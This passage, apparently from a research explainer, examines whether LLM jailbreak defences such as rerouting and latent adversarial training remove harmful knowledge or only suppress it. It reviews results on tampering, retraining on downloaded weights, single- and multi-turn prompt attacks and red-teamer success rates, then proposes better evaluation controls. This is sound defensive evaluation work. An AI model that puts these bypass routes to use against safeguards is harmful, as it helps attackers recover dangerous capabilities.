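Most of this evidence is about unlearning, but a jailbreak defence is meant to stop a model from giving certain answers, which it can do while the knowledge stays in the weights. Developers may even want the knowledge to stay, because answering a student's chemistry questions requires much of the same knowledge an attacker would ask for. Deeb and Roger agree that robustness to jailbreaks doesn't strictly require removal, but they favour it partly because such robustness is so hard to measure.

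Recovery by retraining is therefore evidence against a claim of removal, such as Zou and colleagues', but doesn't by itself show that a defence fails to stop jailbreaks. Someone using a chat service can't retrain the model. In Che and colleagues' experiment, rerouting left nearly all the biology knowledge recoverable by tampering, yet the best prompt attack raised the score by only two points. But retraining is a practical attack for anyone who can download the weights.

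The evidence applies more directly to the rerouting jailbreak defence than to the LAT one. Che and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues used essentially the same rerouting loss as the jailbreak defence, but trained it on biology texts instead of harmful answers, and O'Brien and colleagues applied it at more layers. Their findings about the loss probably hold for the chat model too, but the amount of retraining needed may differ. Sheshadri and colleagues' relearning figures come from models that LAT had trained to forget text. Their jailbreak defence instead trains a model to refuse under perturbation, which puts even less pressure on the model to lose the underlying knowledge. They didn't run the relearning test on that defence, so the 59.9% figure doesn't measure it.

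Tampering results may still help predict jailbreaks, though the nine chat models tested are too few to settle the question. Across these models, Che and colleagues found no clear relationship between the success of tampering and that of single-turn prompt attacks. Tampering success did correlate well with the success of Cascade, a multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs.

A jailbreak can serve as a recovery test. If a defended model gives a detailed and correct harmful answer in an ordinary conversation, it still had the ability to write that answer, unless the attacker supplied the important details. The model can't have learned the ability during the test, because a conversation doesn't change its weights. Li and colleagues' red-teamers obtained harmful answers for about half of their test behaviours from the model defended with rerouting, and for three-quarters from the one defended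 with LAT. However, their graders checked whether the model had complied, not whether its answers were as good as the original model's. A defence could therefore have damaged an ability without removing it, and the success rates wouldn't show the damage.

A better test of jailbreak defences would use the controls from unlearning research. Researchers could fine-tune a defended model on harmless text, or on answers from one category of harm, and then have experts grade its answers in an unrelated category. They would need to fine-tune the undefended model in the same way to see whether the defended one had lost any competence. Where possible, they would also include a model that had never learned the subject.

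That last comparison works for specialised knowledge such as virology, which developers can filter out of the training data. It is much harder for harms like fraud or misinformation, which depend mostly on writing well and understanding people. Deeb and Roger say their method doesn't cover general abilities such as coding either, because it's hard to divide a skill into parts that can't be inferred from each other.
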